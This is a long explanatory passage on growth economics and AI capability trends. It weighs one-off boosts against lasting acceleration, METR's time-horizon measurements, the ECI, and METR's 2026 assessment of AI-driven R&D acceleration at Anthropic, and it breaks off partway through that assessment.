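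Solow left that remainder unexplained. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) explains it with Charles Jones's ideas equation and traces growth in the number of researchers to population growth and the rising share of people who do research. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) adds two more sources of growth: more people in work and a better match between people's talents and their jobs.

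| Source of US growth (percentage points a year) | Fernald and Jones: output per hour, 1950–2007 | Jones: output per person since the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling and skills | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | not included | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of talent | not included | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in research | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

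The table omits capital because capital grew no faster than output. When better technology leads firms to buy more machines, both accounts attribute the resulting growth to technology.

Of these sources, only population growth can continue forever in the model. The others are level effects, and they made up about 80% of growth in the earlier account and 85% in the later one. Jones calculates that if they all ran out and the population kept growing at 1% a year, income per person would grow by only 0.3% a year. It would then double every 230 years instead of every 35.

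The split is rough, as Jones acknowledges. To get the 0.7 points for research, he assumed that a 1% rise in the number of researchers eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of a percent, calculated what population growth would then contribute, and attributed the rest to the rising research share. A different assumption would shift growth between population and the research share. But even if the research share had not risen, schooling, employment and better allocation would still account for half of growth.

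The figure for allocation is also uncertain. Jones takes his 0.3 points from a study of the fall in the share of American doctors, lawyers and managers who were white men, from 94% in 1960 to 60% in 2010. Another study he cites found that manufacturing had become worse at allocating resources, though at least two-thirds of the apparent decline may be measurement error.

The evidence is much firmer for schooling. Americans born in the 1880s spent about seven years in school and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but later generations have gained hardly anything. *Reassessing Longer-Run U.S. Growth* (Fernald 2016) projected that income per person would grow well under 1% a year in the long run, mainly because schooling has levelled off and the population is ageing.

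US growth did not accelerate much over this period, so growth accounting mostly explains why it stayed steady. If steady growth already depended on one-off boosts, even a forecast of continued exponential growth is doubtful. Ever-faster growth would require replacements for those boosts and an additional source of growth.

### How long a boost can last

The number of researchers may still be far below its ceiling. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two for every thousand people. Jones thinks the number could rise three- to sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop, which by his figures would eventually raise income per person by 44% to 91%. Removing the barriers that keep women out of invention could raise annual US growth by up to 0.3 percentage points for a century. Each of these changes can happen only once, but together they could offset much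 of the lost contribution from schooling.

Funding may limit the growth of research sooner than the supply of people does. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) reports that US investment in research, software and entertainment rose from around 1% of national output in the 1930s to more than 6%. Another sixfold rise over the next 90 years would take it to more than a third of national output.

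When the research share stops rising, growth falls back toward its long-run rate at a speed that depends on how quickly research gets harder (1−φ in the ideas equation). Jones estimates this value at about 3 for the whole economy and 0.2 for computer chips. If technology is growing 2% a year and its long-run rate is 1%, growth takes 14 years to fall halfway back using the economy-wide value and 203 years using the value for chips. So in a field like chips, a level effect could look like a growth effect for generations.

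Future growth can't safely rely on population growth either. Women in rich countries have 1.7 children on average, which is too few to keep the population steady without immigration. Jones shows that if the number of researchers shrinks forever, technology approaches a fixed level. If 1−φ is 3, technology is growing 1% a year today and the research workforce shrinks by 1% a year, his formula gives a total future improvement of about 59%.

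### One-off gains in how science is done

Growth accounting measures the number of researchers but not changes in how they work. Scientific journals began in 1665. In the 19th century, universities turned research from an amateur pursuit into a paid profession, a change that a country can make only once. Late in that century, chemical and electrical companies built their own laboratories. After the Second World War, mass higher education supplied many more researchers, and computers took over their calculations.

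In the ideas equation, better methods raise δ, the productivity of each researcher. A reform that permanently doubles δ raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, and the size of the gain depends on 1−φ. If 1−φ is 0.2, technology ends up 32 times higher than it would have been. For the economy as a whole, where 1−φ is 3, it ends up only 26% higher, so even a very large improvement in how people do science brings a modest gain.

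Computers are a partial exception because they kept improving for decades after researchers adopted them. Productivity growth didn't speed up, though, perhaps because experiments and clinical trials still took as long as before. Jones's accounting also includes any gain from better methods in the contribution from the number of researchers. If methods did improve, population growth contributed less than the table shows, and one-off changes contributed more.

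The historian Derek de Solla Price argued in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that the growth of science had to level off. By his count, the world had about ten scientific journals in 1750, a hundred in 1800, a thousand in 1850 and ten thousand in 1900. Depending on the measure, science had doubled every 10 to 15 years for three centuries, while the population took about 50 years to double. If science grew another hundredfold, there would be more scientists than people, and at the old pace that was less than a century away. Price concluded that the exponential growth was the early part of an S-curve, and that science had probably passed the midpoint in the 1940s or 1950s.

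Price also explained the popular statistic that 80% to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and a career lasts 45, seven out of eight of all scientists to date are always still working. The statistic would have been just as true in 1800, so it doesn't show that the present is special.

Growth has slowed since then, as Price expected. According to Jones's figures, the number of US researchers grew 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018, so the doubling time rose from about 21 years to 33. But Price put the midpoint far too early. A symmetrical S-curve can at most double after its midpoint, and the number of US researchers nearly tripled between 1981 and 2018 alone. Price allowed that a process near its ceiling might start on a new S-curve, and China's expansion of research fits that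 description. The combined number of researchers in the rich countries, China and Russia still grew 3% a year after 2003.

### Inventions that can happen only once

The economist Robert Gordon applies the objection to inventions themselves. His clearest example in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) is travel. Until 1830, people travelled no faster than a horse or a sailing ship could carry them. Speeds then rose until the Boeing 707 arrived in 1958, and airliners now fly slightly slower to save fuel. In 1885 the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. Running water ended that work, a gain that could happen only once. Central heating and air conditioning brought rooms to a comfortable temperature, so further control would add little.

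Gordon traces most of these changes to a cluster of inventions between 1870 and 1900, above all electricity, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing. He thinks their effects took about a century to work through the economy. Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, gives the growth of US output per hour:

| Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.50% |
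| 1920–1970 | 2.82% |
| 1970–2014 | 1.62% |
| 1994–2004 only | 2.26% |
| 1970–1994 and 2004–2015 together | 1.38% |
| Gordon's forecast for 2015–2040 | 1.20% |

Schooling and capital contributed about the same amount to growth in each of the three long periods. Growth was faster in the middle period because total factor productivity grew almost three times as quickly as before or after. Official figures may understate this faster growth, since they leave out most of the value of clean water and of the fall in infant mortality from 22% in 1890 to under 1% after 1950.

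Tyler Cowen made a similar argument in *The Great Stagnation* (2011), whose subtitle popularised the phrase "low-hanging fruit". He used the phrase to refer to free land, bright children who had never been to school, and the great inventions. Cowen did not think the slowdown would last forever. The full subtitle, which appears in Equitable Growth's *Is Growth Getting Harder?* (2013), ends with America eventually feeling better.

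Every invention happens only once, including those before 1870, so the fact that nobody can invent electric light again does not limit future growth. Gordon also has to show that later inventions will matter less. He argues that inventions since 1970 have mostly improved entertainment, communication and the handling of information, while food, clothing, housing and transport have changed much more slowly. Industry figures in a Cato Institute volume on the slowdown support this. Industries that produce information technology made up only 2.5% of US output after the war but account for most of the growth in total factor productivity since the 1970s. A sector of that size adds only half a percentage point to national growth even if its productivity rises 20% a year.

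This is good evidence that progress became narrower, but it doesn't show that progress will stay narrow. Gordon's forecast is also less bleak than people often assume. He expects output per hour to grow 1.2% a year, which would make it 35% higher in 2040 than in 2015.

### The computing surge of 1995 to 2004

Productivity growth revived for about a decade when businesses went digital. *Off Its Pinnacle* (Gordon, 2016) goes through the economy sector by sector to explain why the revival ended. In 1970 offices employed large numbers of clerks to retype documents, and by 2005 they had networked computers and flat screens, much like the offices of 2015. By then large retailers had installed bar-code scanners and reorganised their supply chains, and banks had cash machines. Most businesses could replace paper with digital files only once, and by 2004 they had largely done so.

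The surge left output per hour about 9% higher than it would have been at the growth rate of the surrounding years. Growth then slowed, averaging only 0.5% a year from 2010 to 2015. Kurzweil published his law of accelerating returns in 2001, in the middle of the surge.

Chips were still improving at about their old pace when the surge ended, so anyone who watched only the technology could not have foreseen that its effect on the economy was about to fade. A technology may keep improving long after businesses have made the easiest use of it.

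Some economists suspect that growth only appeared to slow because statistics miss free services such as search engines. Jones replies that the slowdown was worse in manufacturing, where output is easier to measure. Total factor productivity growth in manufacturing fell from 1.6% a year before 2003 to 0.4% afterwards, while in private business as a whole it fell from 1.1% to 0.6%. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate that counting free content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014.

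### New boosts for old

All of these boosts have faded or will fade, yet US income per person has stayed close to a 2% growth path for 150 years. Jones suggests that this may be because a new general purpose technology, one that many industries can use, arrived every few decades. Electricity and engines followed steam, and semiconductors came later. A sceptic in 1900 who predicted the end of growth because the existing boosts were running out would have been badly wrong.

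Repeated one-off boosts can sustain growth, which is the best reply to the claim that growth must die away after them, but this offers no support for a singularity. Suppose that every 30 years a new technology doubles researchers' productivity. If 1−φ is 3, each doubling eventually raises the level of technology by 26%, which adds about 0.8% a year to long-run growth. The growth rate would rise and fall with each boost but would have no upward trend. To add twice as much growth, the boosts would have to come every 15 years, or each would have to make researchers four times as productive.

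The one-off boosts don't seem to have become larger or more frequent. Fernald and Jones find that income per person grew 1.76% a year between 1870 and 1929 and 2.23% a year between 1929 and 2007, and they attribute part of that small rise to better measurement. Within the second period, growth slowed from 2.50% a year between 1950 and 1973 to 1.82% between 1973 and 1995. Income per person has risen about twentyfold since 1870, and the growth rate has barely changed.

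The succession of technologies has a weakness even as an argument for constant growth, because it requires boosts of about the right size to keep arriving at about the right time. Fernald and Jones offer a simpler explanation, that research effort in the advanced countries grew by about 4.2% a year. On that view, growth was steady because countries expanded research steadily, and it should slow when that expansion stops.

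The years since 2003 fit this explanation, because both productivity and the number of US researchers have grown more slowly. But a slower rise in research should take a decade or more to have most of its effect, whereas productivity growth fell almost immediately. The end of the computing surge probably explains part of the drop.

The 2% path also comes from a single country that stayed at the frontier. Britain was richer than the United States at the start of the 20th century and poorer by 1929. Japan's income per person reached 86% of the US level in 1995 and later fell to 75%. Neither country stayed on a steady path, even though both had access to the same technologies.

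### Why AI might break the pattern

Jones thinks AI may be just the latest technology to postpone a slowdown. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that most inventions should be viewed this way by default. They would not expect even cheap fusion power to cause explosive growth, which they define as world output growing at least 30% a year. They make an exception for AI that can do most or all human work at low cost.

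Their reason is that labour is the one major input to production that more investment cannot increase, now that higher output no longer leads to a larger population. Electricity and computers made each worker more productive without changing this. If AI could replace workers, companies could buy more labour as they now buy machines.

The r of 0.2 to 0.4 for the US economy seems to rule out acceleration, because research alone can sustain it only if r is above 1. But the threshold is lower if higher output also pays for more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be 0.32. Suppose the economy doubles its machines and its AI workers, including those that do research:

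1. With unchanged technology, twice as many machines and workers produce twice as much.
2. Twice as much research eventually raises technology by about 25%.
3. Output therefore rises about 2.5-fold, which is more than the inputs did.
4. Investing the same share of this output more than doubles the inputs again, so growth speeds up.

The argument still works if land or energy becomes scarce, as long as doubling the machines and workers raises output by more than about 60% before counting any gain in technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before reaching the limit set by the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

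Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that AI could cause explosive growth even if it were a one-off boost. They regard this as the least robust of their arguments. In one example, AI automates 90% of tasks, people move to the remaining 10%, and output rises a hundredfold. Growth would average 58% a year if this took ten years, and 6% if it took 80. A one-off boost could therefore be large enough to look like a singularity for a while. The hundredfold figure assumes almost unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks. With only nine AI workers added for each human one, the gain could not exceed tenfold, even with full automation.

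Overall, they estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. The historical record is relevant mostly to the first half of that forecast. Past machines took over many tasks but never nearly all of them, so we can't learn from their effects what full automation would do, only that partial automation has not been enough to cause explosive growth. In a simple model that Jones describes, income per person grows at the rate of technology growth divided by workers' share of income. If technology grows 1% a year, income per person grows 1.5% when workers receive two-thirds of income, 3% when they receive a third and 10% when they receive a tenth.

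By that model, a century of automation should have reduced workers' share of income and raised growth. For most of the 20th century it did neither, possibly because people created new kinds of work as fast as machines took over the old. A fall in workers' share would therefore be one sign that AI differs from earlier technologies, but a weak one on its own. Fernald and Jones note that the share had already been falling in many countries since about 1980, and US productivity growth did not show a lasting rise.

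## Trends in AI capability and the causes behind them

On the two measures that forecasters use most, AI has improved about twice as fast since early 2024 as it did before. This speed-up may reinforce itself if AI caused it by helping to develop newer AI. If it came from new training methods and a surge in spending, it may fade, as the computing surge of 1995 to 2004 did.

### Two measures of AI capability

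A benchmark is a set of test problems, and it stops being useful once models can solve nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the number as 37. The index uses item-response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams, to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. Models that have taken both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

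However, an ECI point has no meaning outside the index. Epoch sets the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model, at 130 and scores other models relative to it. Epoch scores OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its unit instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

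1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long the successful attempts take.
2. An AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, and models usually finish several times faster than people. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

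The values up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

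METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, put the newer doubling time at about three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. METR updated its measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites the news site The Information for a doubling time of 3.6 months after that update.

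The doubling time roughly halved around 2024 and has hardly changed since. On a hyperbolic path, it would have kept shrinking. The public record looks more like one exponential trend followed by a faster one, although Anthropic's internal index suggests that progress in its own models has sped up again since October 2025.

### What the time horizon leaves out

Estimates for individual models are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and added longer tasks only in the November update.

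A model's time horizon also depends on the success rate required. The Decoder article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as for older models. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar when unreliability is the main problem with such systems.

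Critics also question METR's tasks and its measurements of how long people take to do them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased. METR rates how messy its tasks are on a 16-point scale. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the longer tasks in the original suite averaged 3.2, while writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15. METR acknowledges that its testers, who come to each task without background knowledge, probably take longer than professionals would in their own jobs.

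If the estimates of how long tasks take people are all too long by the same factor, the doubling time of AI's time horizon stays the same. The trend is misleading only if AI improves at different rates on tidy and messy work, which may well be the case. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research depends heavily on such judgement, so the time horizon may overstate how close AI is to taking over its own development.

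### The same progress on different scales

Linear growth in the ECI can correspond to exponential growth in METR's time horizon. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that, among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80% time horizon went with a rise of about five ECI points. If the ECI rises by 15 points a year, close to its recent pace, the horizon doubles about every four months, which is close to what METR measured.

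The table shows a hypothetical series of models whose ECI rises at that pace, on the assumption that every five-point gain doubles the odds of passing a fixed test. In the last column, each doubling of the horizon takes 20% fewer ECI points than the one before.

| Month | ECI | Pass rate on the fixed test | Horizon, 5 points per doubling | Horizon, fewer points each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 6% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
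| 8 | 160 | 20% | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| 16 | 170 | 50% | 16 hours | 148 hours |
| 20 | 175 | 67% | 32 hours | infinite |
| 32 | 190 | 94% | 256 hours | none |

The same models show linear progress on the ECI, an S-curve on the test, exponential growth on one version of the horizon and hyperbolic growth on the other.

The last column is more plausible than it looks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out in an appendix that an AI able to do everything human experts can, at a given success rate, has an infinite horizon at that rate, because no task is too long for it. If anyone builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. But as the table shows, this could happen without any acceleration in the ECI, so an infinite time horizon would not by itself be evidence of an intelligence explosion.

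Todd gives a reason to expect this upward bend: an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. A reader of his post replied that junior programmers who can handle a multi-week task cannot necessarily direct a multi-year project. METR found that an exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* likewise finds little support yet for faster-than-exponential growth on METR's measure, but proposes comparing AI's success rate with people's at each task length, since people fail at long tasks too.

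Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

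That easy stretch, which models crossed in 2023 and 2024, probably doesn't explain the acceleration. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so it doesn't account for the flat stretch. METR's published horizons match Nguyen and Fithian's separate ability scores almost exactly once the two are on the same scale. The ECI, which doesn't use human time, also changed pace in early 2024.

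### Reinforcement learning as a one-off boost

Until 2024, AI companies improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more data. In September of that year, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming problems, and the training makes successful approaches more likely.

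A company can introduce such a method only once, and at first the method can grow much faster than the company's total computing power because it starts so small. Suppose reinforcement learning begins with 1% of training compute and grows 100-fold a year, while the rest grows fivefold:

| Years | Reinforcement learning | All other training | Share for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
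| 0.5 | 10 | 221 | 4% |
| 1 | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 1,107 | 47% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2,475 | 80% |

After about a year and a half, reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the rest of training. To keep it growing at the same pace for another six months, the company would need six times as much compute in total. If the company can afford only fivefold growth a year, growth in reinforcement learning compute has to slow to about that rate. If every tenfold increase in that compute brings the same gain in ability, reinforcement learning's contribution falls from two such gains a year to 0.7.

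A temporary speed-up would have a level effect, because the models would keep the ability they had gained. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that if horizons doubled every three and a half months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about ten times longer than on the old trend, a lead of roughly two years.

Using more computation per answer gives a similar boost. A reasoning model can often solve a harder problem if it runs for longer, but the user pays for the extra computation every time. Todd estimates that AI could do an hour of a programmer's work for about 30 cents, compared with $30 for a person. Users could therefore pay for 100 times as much computation before the AI cost as much as the programmer. If computation per answer grew tenfold a year, it would reach that limit in two years. After that, computation per answer could grow only as fast as computing got cheaper.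 The price of computing has historically fallen about 30% a year, so the same money buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year.

### The slowdown forecast for 2026 or 2027

*METR Time Horizons* used this reasoning to forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of computing budgets, and that doubling times would return to about seven months. It allowed that progress might instead speed up if AI became useful enough in research. The post also cited Toby Ord's argument that recent gains came mainly from longer computation, which would also imply an early return to the older pace. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

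Progress showed early signs of slowing, but the slowdown did not last. One reader of the post noted that the 80% time horizon had stagnated after GPT-4, risen quickly as companies expanded reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. The 80% horizon then rose from about one hour for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Todd, to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview two months later, according to Naam. At one doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about 1.2 hours.

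The forecast slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR's doubling time was still about three and a half months. This is weaker evidence against a slowdown than it seems, because a trend fitted over several years reacts slowly to a recent change. If the doubling time had been 3.5 months for two years and then seven months from January 2026, the average from 2024 to November 2026 would have been 4.1 months. The observed average of 3.6 months is evidence against a full return to the old seven-month pace, but not against a milder slowdown or one that began in the autumn.

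Comparing individual models can't settle which pace is right either. Claude Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours in February, and seven months of growth from there would give 46 hours at the fast pace or 24 at the slow pace. GPT-6 Astra's figure, a working week, is closer to 46, but the difference between the two forecasts is much smaller than the uncertainty about the starting value.

AI companies rarely publish how they divide their training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether reinforcement learning has reached its limit. Even if the forecast is right about that boost, it may be wrong about overall progress if another source of progress has replaced it.

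### The jump to Claude Mythos

Larger models are one candidate for the replacement. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Claude Mythos Preview made about six months' progress in two. Todd offered four possible explanations:

- It might be a fluke, or Anthropic might simply be catching up with its competitors.
- Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount.
- AI might be acquiring general skills that make ever-longer tasks easier.
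- AI might be making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

He thought the most plausible explanations were catching up, chance and a large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times larger. If a company's training compute normally grows fivefold a year, a sudden fivefold increase provides a year's growth at once, and the company would then have to wait about a year before the next increase to return to its usual path.

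Other evidence pointed to a single step. Anthropic reported that Mythos was almost six points above the earlier trend on its index, while Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that it released soon after announcing Mythos, was about one point above. When outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale, Mythos was roughly on the trend for the whole industry. Marcus cited this as a reason not to panic. It also fits the idea that the jump was a one-time catch-up by Anthropic.

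More recent models make it less likely that the acceleration was a one-time jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the results from Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. METR, which examined those results, attributes most of the lasting speed-up to AI's help with research. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case the later acceleration partly reflects a low starting rate.

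### How long spending can grow

Most of these boosts need more computing power, so the budget for chips matters more than any single method. *METR Time Horizons* cites research finding that training compute grew three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as time horizons did before 2024. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year and its price falls 30% a year, spending has to grow about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a company that spends $10 billion a year would need to spend almost $900 billion a year five years later. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in compute will slow after 2030 because continuing it would cost trillions of dollars.

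Spending could last longer if AI revenue funded the expansion. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and Todd put the annual pace in early 2026 at eightfold. Revenue that funds further expansion is the economic loop from growth theory, and it is the only cause in this group that clearly reinforces itself. But revenue cannot outgrow the economy for long unless AI also makes the economy grow much faster. Todd also notes that the growth rate rose recently partly because Anthropic, the fastest-growing company, became a larger share of the total, and that this effect fades once Anthropic makes up most of the industry.

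New methods could also replace the old ones, as in Kurzweil's cascade of technologies. Reinforcement learning is one example. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that it added roughly two extra years of progress without making compute costs grow any faster. If researchers keep finding methods like that, AI could keep improving at its fast exponential rate. But a single change of pace in 2024 is not much evidence that such methods will get bigger or more frequent, as a singularity would require.

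### An S-curve fitted too early

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that progress might already be levelling off. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows towards a ceiling, fell on 6 June 2025.

They also proposed a cause, using a more detailed model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for reasoning. In this model, basic abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model appeared, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Growth looks exponential while one technology takes over from another, and it levels off unless a new breakthrough arrives. The idea is sensible and close to the objection that past growth came from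 a succession of one-off boosts. But it doesn't predict when the next breakthrough will come, and they left that question to others.

The simple S-curve soon failed. This kind of curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which was around June 2025. The best models then had time horizons of roughly two hours, so the ceiling can't have been much above four hours. METR had already published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, but the preprint's data didn't include that model. On 20 February, 11 days after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14 hours, which it corrected to 12 in March. Even the lower end of the corrected confidence interval was 5 hours.

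The more detailed model did little better. Its forecast stayed close to METR's old exponential trend until July 2026 and levelled off after that. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's value in the paper's data would give about seven hours by July, less than half of what METR had measured for Mythos by May. A later version of the paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, still claims that the inflection point has passed.

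Part of the problem was how Ge and colleagues fitted the simple curve. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. On that scale, a 50% error on a 4-minute model adds 4 to the total, while a 10% error on a 160-minute model adds 256. The last few models therefore determine almost the whole curve. The S-curve had a far smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR had not tried to minimise that quantity. They also said they meant only to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to offer a rigorous one, but their own result turned out to be even more fragile.

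### Why a fitted curve cannot locate the bend

A better fitting method would not have solved the problem. METR warns that when only the left side of an S-curve is visible, tiny differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. Suppose a horizon would double every four months if there were no ceiling:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Current doubling time | Time until the inflection point |
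|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 months | 27 months |
| 5% | 4.2 months | 17 months |
| 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 8 months | now |

A forecaster would have to distinguish a doubling time of 4.4 months from one of 4.0 to know whether the inflection point was one year away or more than two. Estimates for METR's faster trend already range from three to four months, depending on which models people include. By the time the slowdown is large enough to measure, the inflection point is only months away or already past. A slight upward bend toward hyperbolic growth is just as hard to detect.

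In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve (also called a sigmoid) but denies that we can infer from this when the bend will come. His leading example of a premature prediction is the S-curve forecast of February 2026. He also cites United Nations projections that falling birth rates would level off, and forecasts made year after year that the growth of solar power would stop rising.

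According to Alexander, the best way to predict a bend is to understand what produces the trend. Epidemiologists can forecast the end of an epidemic from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. An engineer could have calculated from the limits of the last type of engine that the airspeed record would stop at about 3,500 km/h. The argument about reinforcement learning's share of compute is a forecast of this kind. Its weakness is that it predicts when one boost will end but not what will replace it.

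When nobody understands a process, Alexander defaults to Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will typically last about as long again as it already has. Dating the current era of AI from 2019, he gives the trend a median of seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two. But the estimate depends on which trend we mean. The faster pace began only in early 2024, so as of December 2026 the same formula gives it about a 40% chance of changing within two years. That change could be another acceleration, since the rule covers any change in the trend.

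## Measurements inside AI companies

Lindy's Law is a rule for trends whose causes nobody can see. AI companies can see many causes that outsiders have to guess at, including how they divide their computing power, how good their unreleased models are, and how much research their own AI systems do. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR study records of this kind, while Google and OpenAI reported on themselves. The findings differ on whether AI has sped up AI research overall. Even the most striking result, METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, covers only about a year.

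### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's research and development (R&D) from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the long extracts Zvi reprints, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, staff surveys and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

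METR drew its own conclusions but relied on Anthropic for the evidence. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for the project. METR's team was the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, EconoTimes reports in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

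METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on the removed evidence, and some of them did. METR concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than METR would like.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. This agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both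 start from the same data.

### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR's main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which tracks progress on benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

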